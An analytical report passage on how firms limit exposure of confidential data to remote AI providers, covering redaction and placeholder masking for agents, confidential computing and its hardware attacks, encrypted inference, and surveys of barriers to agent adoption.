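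*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measures how much confidential business information survives redaction. It contains 514 texts, two thirds of them e-mails from the energy company Enron, and lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts. Written policies determine which facts are confidential. Masking words removed only 36 to 52 percent of the confidential facts, depending on the model. The most thorough method, in which GPT-5-mini rewrote each text twice, removed 80.9 percent but kept only 37.6 percent of the harmless facts.

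A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary office computer, came close to that result by the same method. It removed 75.8 percent of the confidential facts and kept 44.4 percent of the harmless ones. A larger filter would therefore not solve the problem, because business e-mails often mix confidential and harmless facts in the same sentence.

A system can also score low on leakage because it sends little to the remote provider. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on 1,300 invented prompts. Redaction alone left 15.3 percent of personal details at least partly visible. Combining it with rephrasing and local answering reduced this to 0.6 percent, but mainly because the local model answered 94 percent of those requests. The researchers did not measure the quality of its answers.

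Redaction did worst on descriptions such as "the CFO of Acme Corp whose wife works at the competitor", 95.0 percent of which remained at least partly visible. This measure is strict, since it counts any surviving run of four characters, and only 11.4 percent of the descriptions survived whole. Still, removing "Acme Corp" leaves the wife's job, which may be enough for someone who knows the industry to identify the CFO.

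### Placeholders that tools can use

PAPILLON handles one request at a time, while an agent's tool results bring in new private details at every step. The tools also need real values, because a database cannot look up a customer whose number the filter has deleted.

The usual solution is for local software to replace sensitive values with placeholders in each request and restore them in the model's replies. In the invoice case, the software would replace Harlow's customer number with CUSTOMER_1 before the first request. When the remote model generates a query for CUSTOMER_1's payments, the software would restore the real number, run the query on the firm's own database, and mask the result before the next request.

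Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection*, tested this loop on questions about hospital records. Private values reached the remote model in 78.5 percent of trials without protection, and in 1.0 percent of protected trials with a DeepSeek model. In the protected trials, that model answered 84.2 percent of the questions correctly, but only 4.8 percent when the researchers stopped the software from restoring the real values.

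The method was less reliable on a shopping task, where private search terms still reached the remote model in 7 to 12 percent of trials. The researchers checked only for the private values or close variants, so they would have missed anything the remote model could infer from the surrounding text.

Agents also need placeholders that resemble the data they replace. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) found that agents completed only 2.5 percent of 200 simple tasks when a filter replaced file paths and passwords with generic labels. SlotGuard keeps the useful part of a path, such as the folder and file type, and replaces a password with a fake one in the same format. With SlotGuard, agents completed 89.5 to 100 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, compared with 93.5 to 100 percent without a filter.

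SlotGuard also caught all 852 passwords and keys that its designers had planted in test conversations. Secrets in real logs are less predictable, and the designers warn that it will miss some. In the invoice case, SlotGuard could have replaced the database password in request 3 before the provider saw it. Its basic rewriting takes about 14 millionths of a second per step, so it would not noticeably slow an agent down.

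Amounts of money are harder to mask because the model has to reason about them. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the remote model labels such as BALANCE and RENT instead of the amounts. The remote model plans a subtraction, and a tool on the user's side does it with the real numbers. In the invoice case, the remote model could find the shortfall this way without seeing €48,200 or €45,790.

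Sending false numbers instead works badly. The remote model may do the subtraction itself and return a wrong answer that the local software cannot correct. If the firm multiplies every amount by the same secret factor, the arithmetic still works, but the ratios between amounts stay the same. The provider can divide the scaled versions of €45,790 and €48,200 to get 0.95, which reveals the 5 percent discount. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) studies the related problem of numbers that leak across linked prompts.

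Yuan and colleagues tested PAAC on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Gemini 3 Flash did the planning remotely, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters did the masking locally.

| System and masking | Airline: tasks solved | Airline: leakage | Shop: tasks solved | Shop: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAAC, no masking | 84.7% | – | 89.8% | – |
| PAAC, names, dates and similar details masked | 64.7% | 5.6% | 69.3% | 5.6% |
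| PAAC, products and other details masked too | 64.0% | 15.7% | 58.5% | 16.2% |
| PAPILLON in an agent loop, same strict masking | 54.7% | 94.4% | 39.8% | 95.5% |

PAAC's accuracy on the shop tasks fell by 31 points as privacy rules tightened, although Yuan and colleagues write that it stays stable. An accounts department that masked everything it considered sensitive might lose a similar share of its completed investigations. PAPILLON leaked far more than the 7.5 percent originally reported, but PAAC's designers had adapted PAPILLON themselves and paired it with a different local model.

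The leakage figures count private details from the user's request but not from tool results, which contain nearly all the private information in the invoice case.

Even if masking were perfect, the provider could see the firm's workflow. It would receive the tool descriptions and the rules for settling disputes, and it would see that CUSTOMER_1 paid less than the invoice amount after a late delivery. Local filtering therefore protects the information that Xu and colleagues refer to better than the workflows.

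### Machines their operators cannot read

Encryption normally protects data on a disk or a network, but a server has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it. Anyone who controls the server can then read the prompt in the server's memory. Confidential computing uses special hardware to prevent this, so the remote model can work on the full text without a filter.

The processor generates a temporary key, which it does not expose, and uses it to encrypt what it writes to memory, so someone who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. Nvidia's recent AI chips have a similar mode that blocks outside access to their memory and encrypts data on its way to and from the processor.

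Encrypted memory would be of little use if the operator could load a program that copied every prompt to a log. The hardware therefore computes a fingerprint of the running software and signs it with a key tied to the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Before request 1, the invoice agent's software would compare this fingerprint with the one it expected. If they matched, it would encrypt the request so that only that machine could read it. If the program had been modified, the fingerprints would differ and the agent would send nothing.

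The same check can protect keys that have to outlast a single machine. The temporary memory key disappears when a machine restarts, so a service that runs on many machines needs shared, longer-lived keys to read its stored data. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a key server that releases these keys only after a machine has proved what it is running. In an ordinary data center, the key server instead trusts management software that the operator controls.

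Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, applies these ideas to requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to servers whose software fingerprint appears in a public log, and encrypts it so that other machines cannot read it. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to inspect. The servers have no remote login for administrators and delete each request after answering it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes a comparable system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages for its AI features.

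### The slowdown on current chips

Confidential computing only slightly slows the chips that run most large models. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that it reduced the number of tokens Nvidia's H100 could process by 4 to 8 percent, and that the loss shrank as the workload grew. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent on a carefully configured system with the newer B200. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40 percent because of settings that an operator can change.

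A server that normally handles 7,300 invoice investigations a day would handle about 220 fewer if throughput fell by 3 percent and about 2,600 fewer if it fell by 35 percent. Much of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between chips, which matters more for a model too large for a single chip. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, so a buyer should repeat the test with its own model.

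### What a customer still has to trust

An attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. If the provider keeps the source code secret, the customer can see that the fingerprint has not changed but cannot tell whether the program logs prompts. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, plans to publish the code behind its confidential service so that auditors can check this, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026).

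Someone also has to check what code the provider runs. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that public logs of attestations and code changes let an auditor find out later what ran on a given day. This could expose a dishonest update, but only after the firm had sent its data. The size and timing of encrypted packets can still reveal a conversation's topic, as Whisper Leak showed.

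An incident in November 2026 showed that the label "private inference" does not guarantee that prompts stay private. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. Miller identifies one of the three as apparently Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware. Such providers carry at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, so finding one among the three is more than chance would suggest, though three is a very small sample. The disconnection does not prove that anyone broke the hardware's protection, since a prompt can also leak before it reaches the protected machine.

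### Attacks from inside the data center

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that breaks confidential computing hardware if the attacker has physical access to the server. They placed a circuit board between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, and the team used these repetitions to recover secret keys.

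On Intel machines, these included the keys that sign attestations, so the team could forge attestations and make a program running without Nvidia's protection appear protected. On AMD machines, the team extracted other signing keys from a protected program, but not the attestation key, which AMD keeps in a separate security processor. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but an attacker would also need control of the server's operating system.

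A few weeks earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had presented Battering RAM, a $50 device for attacking servers that use an older type of memory. Intel and AMD told both teams that their products are not designed to withstand physical tampering.

That reply is reasonable for protection against hackers, who usually work remotely. It is less reassuring to a customer who wants protection from the operator, whose staff can open the server. A provider can reduce the risk with locked racks, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a machine alone, but the customer then relies on the provider's procedures again. A forged attestation could also come from a machine somewhere else, so a careful customer would want proof of which data center the machine is in.

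Even so, the attack takes far more effort than reading a log. An employee curious about Harlow's bank details would have to install a device in the right server without anyone noticing.

### Which models were available by December 2026

On November 25, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of customers. OpenAI had introduced the plan at its developer conference on September 29 (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026). The product was in an early "alpha" stage and had no published price (product page, quoted in 凤凰网, *OpenAI测试“私密推理*, 2026), so most firms could not yet use it.

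Anthropic has published a white paper on confidential computing. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards offer a different protection. Customers can hold the storage keys, but Anthropic's software still decrypts the text to process it. Google announced in April 2025 that customers would be able to run Gemini on Nvidia servers in their own data centers. Confidential computing on those servers protects Google's weights from the customer and the customer's prompts from outsiders.

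Cohere has offered its own models through confidential computing since September 2026, on machines that each serve a single customer. Confidential AI advertises the open-weight Kimi K3. For a firm that would otherwise run an open-weight model on ordinary rented servers, confidential computing adds protection from the cloud company.

Neither confidential computing nor a local filter would have kept Fable 5 available in June, and neither makes a model resist injected instructions.

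### Computing on encrypted text

In principle, a provider could run a model without decrypting the prompt. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers so that the customer can decrypt a correct result, and nobody has to trust the provider's hardware. But the encrypted numbers are much larger. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), a full-size encrypted block holds 32,768 numbers in about 29 megabytes, or roughly 880 bytes for a number that normally takes two. The fastest current systems are also far too slow for an agent. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026) reports running a 128-token prompt through Meta's Llama 3 8B on an H100 4.51 times faster than an earlier system, which took 1,651.9 seconds. The new time works out to about six minutes. If the time grew in proportion to length, the invoice agent's 16,500 distinct tokens would take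 about 13 hours, on a model with less than a three-hundredth of Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several chips, which shortens the wait but requires more hardware.

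## What studies of firms say holds agents back

Local filters and confidential computing can speed up the adoption of agents only if data exposure is slowing it. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking the people who build agents. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in software development. Seven of the companies had more than 1,000 employees.

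The researchers gave each company a level from 0 to 5 for the most advanced practice in its everyday work, and recorded experiments separately.

| Level | What the company uses in everyday work | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tools that employees find for themselves | 0 |
| 1 | Assistants the company provides, mainly for writing, fixing and explaining code | 7 |
| 2 | Agents that each handle one limited task, such as reviewing code or analyzing logs | 4 |
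| 3 | Several agents that share out work under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents that build complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5 | Agents that monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves | 0 |

Four of the companies had tried more advanced agents than they used in everyday work, so something other than the lack of a working prototype was holding them back.

### Confidentiality and three other barriers

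The practitioners described four recurring barriers. Agents often lacked information because it was scattered across departments or too long for the model's context. They did badly on a company's own programming languages, software packages and hardware, which rarely appear in training data. Their output varied from run to run, and no automatic test could establish that it did what the engineer intended. Confidentiality rules limited what information could leave the company's premises.

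Because of those rules, companies often used smaller models on their own machines, which practitioners rated as less capable than the large cloud models. Industrial firms thus accepted worse agents to keep their information in-house, which is close to what Xu and colleagues described in 2023. But they still built agents. One company with its own programming languages and hardware ran local models in an isolated environment. This dealt with its concerns about confidentiality and changing model versions, though adapting the models to its languages was expensive and only partly worked. The same company actively used code-review agents, which reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

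The ratings are the practitioners' impressions. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues did not test the models against each other, so their study shows that some firms give up capability to keep their data confidential, but not how much.

It is also unclear how many of the 12 companies reported confidentiality as a barrier. The researchers sorted the companies into five groups and listed a barrier for a group if at least one company in it reported it. They listed confidentiality for three groups with nine companies in total, so between three and nine companies reported it. They listed unpredictable output and trouble supplying the right information for all five groups.

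A sample of 12 companies is too small to show whether confidentiality slowed them down. All seven Level 1 companies belong to groups with a confidentiality barrier and the Level 3 company does not, which is consistent with that explanation. But the Level 3 company also had a single cloud platform and few old systems, which would have made agents easier to deploy anyway.

Companies limited by confidentiality also faced other constraints. Every Level 2 company required a person to verify the agents' output, and one company under safety regulation used two people for each code review. Moving the model in-house would not have solved two other problems. Safety rules hindered a Level 2 company's experimental set of agents for assessing risks, because the system could not provide the documented limits on its behavior that the rules required. A Level 1 company avoided AI for embedded code, the software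 inside devices, because reviewing and debugging the results was too difficult.

Firms also raised service robustness. Those that used outside vendors wanted contracts that kept old model versions available, because reproducing an old result requires the version that produced it.

The researchers recruited people through professional networks, which favored companies that already knew a lot about AI. Less experienced firms might report different barriers, or might not have got far enough with AI to encounter these.

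### Teams with agents in production

Teams that had already deployed agents seemed much less concerned about data exposure. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Finance, technology and corporate services were the most common fields.

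Of the deployed agents, 69 percent retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Every question was optional, and this figure appears to represent 20 of 29 agents. Even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 51 to 83 percent, and the researchers recruited largely through their own events and contacts. Still, the answers show that confidential data does not automatically keep an agent out of production.

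The researchers asked the same teams to rank five kinds of development problem. "Core technical performance", which includes reliability, came first for 38 percent. "Compliance and user trust", which includes privacy, came first for 17 percent, and "transparency and governance" for 3 percent. The rest put either data and model integrity or system integration first.

This ranking is weaker evidence about security than it looks, because teams could not rank security separately. The categories grouped resistance to manipulation with testing and connecting to old systems, and privacy with regulation and users' trust. The interviews support the conclusion more directly, since practitioners said they put quality and correctness ahead of security. But most of them were engineers, and a company's lawyers might have answered differently.

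Teams often handled security by limiting what the agent could do. Six of the 20 gave their agents read-only access, so a person had to make any changes. Three ran them in sandboxes or simulations. These measures do not reduce the data that the provider receives.

Teams relied on contracts to protect privacy. Pan and colleagues give the example of a healthcare team whose agent handles medical records and whose agreements forbid model providers from training on them. Such a clause does not cover storage or court orders, but the team evidently found the remaining risk acceptable.

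### Why teams chose closed models

Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models. Their engineers generally tried the most powerful models they could get and kept whichever worked best. The model's price hardly mattered because it was small compared with the cost of the doctors or senior engineers whose time the agent saved.

Three of the 20 teams used open-weight models, and Pan and colleagues give cost and regulation as the reasons. One of the three had a very large volume of maintenance work and already owned suitable chips, so cost seems to explain its choice. Rules against sharing sensitive data therefore seem to have decided the choice for at most two teams.

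A newer model from the provider can break an agent, even if the model is better in general, because teams adjust their instructions, tools and tests to the behavior of one model. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Teams were also reluctant to fine-tune models, partly because they would have to repeat the work after each upgrade.

These upgrades made agents more expensive to maintain, but the researchers report no team giving up its agent or switching to downloaded weights because of them. The teams seem to have wanted better models more than stable ones.

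Some individual users have the opposite preference. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves. Members valued the consistency of local models and regarded commercial APIs as opaque and unreliable. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, excluding hardware, and would have cost $400 through the cheapest API. Members also complained that open models were generally less capable. People who join such a forum already like running models, so their views are a poor guide to what a company would choose.

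### Firms that never started

A study of deployed agents leaves out firms that wanted an agent but gave up on having one. Suppose that 100 firms want an agent, and 60 of them use closed models. The other 40 consider their data too sensitive for a closed API, so 10 run an open-weight model and 30 give up. A researcher who studied the 70 working agents would find that 86 percent used closed models, but would miss the 30 firms that gave up because of data exposure.

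If data exposure stopped no firms, and 14 of the 100 chose open models to save money, the researcher would again find closed models in 86 percent of the agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 17 of 20 teams, or 85 percent, used closed models, which fits both cases equally well.

Recruitment adds to the problem because teams could accept an interview only if their company's policies allowed it, and a company that forbids its engineers to send data to OpenAI may also forbid them to describe their systems to researchers. *Agentic AI in Industry* is somewhat better in this respect because it includes companies that tried an agent and held it back.

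General business surveys include firms that don't use AI, but they rarely ask about agents. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) that about 35 percent of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, up from about 12 percent in late 2023. When asked what had prevented or delayed adoption, 41 percent reported no barrier. Lack of expertise was among the most common obstacles, named by about 18 percent of firms with 100 to 249 employees. Between 7 and 14 percent named cost, depending on firm size. Fewer firms named regulation, employees' concerns or a lack of suitable products.

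The ONS figures are not strong evidence against Xu and colleagues' claim because they leave out relevant firms. The survey excludes finance and insurance, where customer data is especially sensitive, so it would miss a bank that had ruled out closed APIs. The published breakdown of barriers also excludes businesses that said they had not attempted to use AI.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used about 117,000 responses to a US Census Bureau survey and found that 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Use was highest in information, professional services and finance, where it reached 50 to 60 percent among very large firms. Strict duties of confidentiality have evidently not kept large banks and law firms away from AI altogether. However, large firms can negotiate better contracts or run their own models, so their high rate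 of use doesn't show how much data they send to providers.

Only about one in ten businesses answered the Census survey, and those that did may be more or less interested in AI than the rest.

### Surveys that ask about privacy

Many respondents choose privacy when surveys list it as a reason for holding back, but it is seldom the most common answer. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports the reasons small firms gave for not adopting AI: cost (53 percent), lack of skills (46 percent), concerns about privacy and data (38 percent) and lack of time (37 percent). The support service Enterprise Nation produced the survey with Google, Sage, Dell and Square, which all sell technology to small firms and so have an interest in presenting the obstacles as ones that a product or training course could remove.

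In a UK government study of technology adoption, 17 percent of businesses called data privacy or security a barrier, compared with 19 percent for government regulation and 16 percent for difficulty integrating the technology. More businesses said each factor helped adoption than said it hindered it. The study covered several technologies, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI.

Employees can also avoid using AI after their company has deployed it. Jones (2026), in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, reports Gallup data in which nearly half of workers who did not use AI had ethical objections or concerns about data privacy and security. That figure combines both reasons, so the share with privacy concerns alone is smaller.

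These percentages do not measure how much privacy concerns reduce adoption. A small firm could select cost, skills and privacy as obstacles, and might still have no use for AI if all three disappeared. Statistics Canada found that 52.7 percent of businesses had no plans to use AI (Friesen, 2026, *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story*). Many of these may not need it. An earlier ONS analysis found that difficulty identifying a use was one of the most common obstacles, along with cost and lack of expertise.

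Measured adoption rates depend heavily on how researchers ask. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the UK, Germany and Australia. Of these, 69 percent said their firms used AI, almost four times the rate in the American Census data. The average executive used AI for only 1.5 hours a week, so much of the difference may come from firms where people use a chatbot occasionally.

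None of these surveys separates agents from other AI, so a firm that lets its staff draft letters with a chatbot but keeps agents away from its customer database would count as an adopter in all of them. Among UK firms that used AI in June 2026, only 10 percent told the ONS that they used it extensively.

Nevertheless, the share of UK businesses using AI doubled from 16 to 32 percent in a year, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026). Closed APIs exposed data by design throughout that year, so exposure cannot have stopped the firms that adopted AI. These firms may have obtained better contract terms or may use AI only for work that is not sensitive.

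### What developers use

If fear of closed APIs were driving adoption, firms would be moving to models they can run themselves. The largest public record of which models people use comes from the routing service OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. Closed models from outside China handled 70 percent of the tokens on average. The share handled by open-weight models grew to about a third by the end of the year studied.

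This growth is weak evidence about data exposure, because a developer who picks an open-weight model on OpenRouter still sends every prompt to OpenRouter and to the company that hosts the model. Use of open-weight models rose when strong ones such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 came out, and it stayed higher afterwards, which suggests developers chose them for their quality and price.

The traffic also differs from a typical company's. Creative role-play was one of the most popular uses, and counting tokens gives great weight to agents that resend their history with every request.

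OpenRouter's data undercounts private use of open-weight models because it leaves out firms that run them on their own machines. It also undercounts use of closed models because it leaves out firms that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company. Aubakirova and colleagues write that closed models set the standard for "regulated or enterprise workloads", but their records did not include the text of prompts, and they did not measure which requests came from regulated firms. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies.

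A more direct count for companies' own agents is that 17 of 20 teams used closed models. If those teams were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 64 to 95 percent. Most deployed agents therefore seem to use closed models, although Xu and colleagues expected industrial users to avoid them.

### Four ways to slow adoption

"Substantially constrained" could mean that a firm has no agent, adopts one later than it otherwise would, uses a weaker model, or keeps the agent away from sensitive data. The evidence for each is quite different.

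Practitioners in *Agentic AI in Industry* said that confidentiality led to the use of smaller local models. Firms that could not accept Anthropic's storage rule in 2026 and stayed on older Claude models also lost capability. The loss is larger for a firm that can afford to run only a small model than for one that can run the best open-weight models.

There is also fair evidence that some firms restrict what their agents can reach. In five of the 20 case studies by Pan and colleagues, connecting an agent to old systems with existing security and compliance requirements limited its functions or narrowed its deployment. One company in *Agentic AI in Industry* had a cloud search system that could read only documents stored in the cloud. A similar restriction might let the invoice agent see payments but not the sales e-mails, so it would never find the 5 percent discount. But such restrictions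 are far from universal, since 20 of the 29 deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

The causes of delay are harder to identify. Samsung kept most of its staff off outside chatbots for about three years, clearly because of data exposure, but it offered in-house tools in the meantime. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released agents to their own employees before customers, citing both reliability and security. Two teams in regulated fields also spent months collecting and labeling test cases, which a firm running its model locally would need too.

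The evidence is weakest for firms with no agent at all. In a survey of small firms, 38 percent said privacy and data were holding them back from AI, but the survey did not establish how many would otherwise have adopted it. In the clearest accounts of agents that companies built or considered and then kept out of everyday work, such as the risk-assessment agents, the reason given is that their output was hard to check.

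### When one reason hides another

Unreliable output looks like a stronger obstacle than confidentiality. It appears in every group of companies in *Agentic AI in Industry*, and it is part of technical performance, the top-ranked obstacle in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Practitioners in *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) also described problems with reliability and trust in production, along with limited tools and complicated engineering.

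But confidentiality rules can limit a firm to a less reliable model. Suppose a cloud model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and the small local model that the firm's security rules allow gets it right 95 percent of the time. If errors are independent, the cloud model completes about 90 percent of ten-step tasks and the local one about 60 percent. The firm might abandon the local agent and correctly report in a survey that its output was unreliable, even though it would have kept the agent if it could have used the cloud model.

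Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found that an agent may also do badly because it lacks relevant documents, which confidentiality rules may keep out of its reach. One participant said it was unfair to compare agents with developers because "the agents do not have all the information".

A complaint about cost can also stem from a concern about confidentiality. The price of a closed model was negligible for teams that had deployed agents, yet cost was the most common complaint among small firms. This is partly because small firms have less money and fewer specialists for any new technology. But a small accounting firm that won't send its clients' records to a provider also has to pay for a server and someone to run it. If it can't afford them, it may cite cost even though the underlying reason is privacy.

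Surveys of stated reasons could also overstate the effect of data exposure. A manager who has no idea what to do with an agent may cite privacy, which is a respectable reason, rather than admit this. The surveys could therefore err in either direction, and adding more respondents would not fix this.

Reliability would still limit agents even if data exposure were no longer a risk. The most advanced company in *Agentic AI in Industry* reported no confidentiality barrier, but people there still had to check whether the agents' answers made sense. In the survey of deployed agents, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Without the exposure risk, firms that now use small local models could use better ones, but most would probably keep their human reviewers.

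### A comparison that providers could make

Records of what customers did after a change in data terms would be better evidence than the reasons they give. Anthropic's storage rule of June 2026 affected customers with zero data retention but not ordinary business customers, so the two groups could be compared.

Anthropic could compare how much of their agents' work each group moved to Fable. Suppose ordinary customers moved 40 percent in the first month and customers with zero data retention moved 15 percent. Part of that 25-point gap might exist because banks adopt every new model slowly. If the gap had been 10 points after an earlier release with no storage rule, the rule's own effect would be about 15 points:

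*effect = (40 − 15) − (25 − 15) = 15*

Here the earlier release has ordinary customers at 25 percent and the others at 15.

The calculation assumes that the difference between the two groups would otherwise have stayed the same. Because of the government's suspension order, the comparison would have to start with Fable's return in July. Anthropic would also have to exclude customers it had temporarily exempted from storage. The result would measure how many firms accepted an older model to avoid storage, but it would leave out firms that had never become customers.
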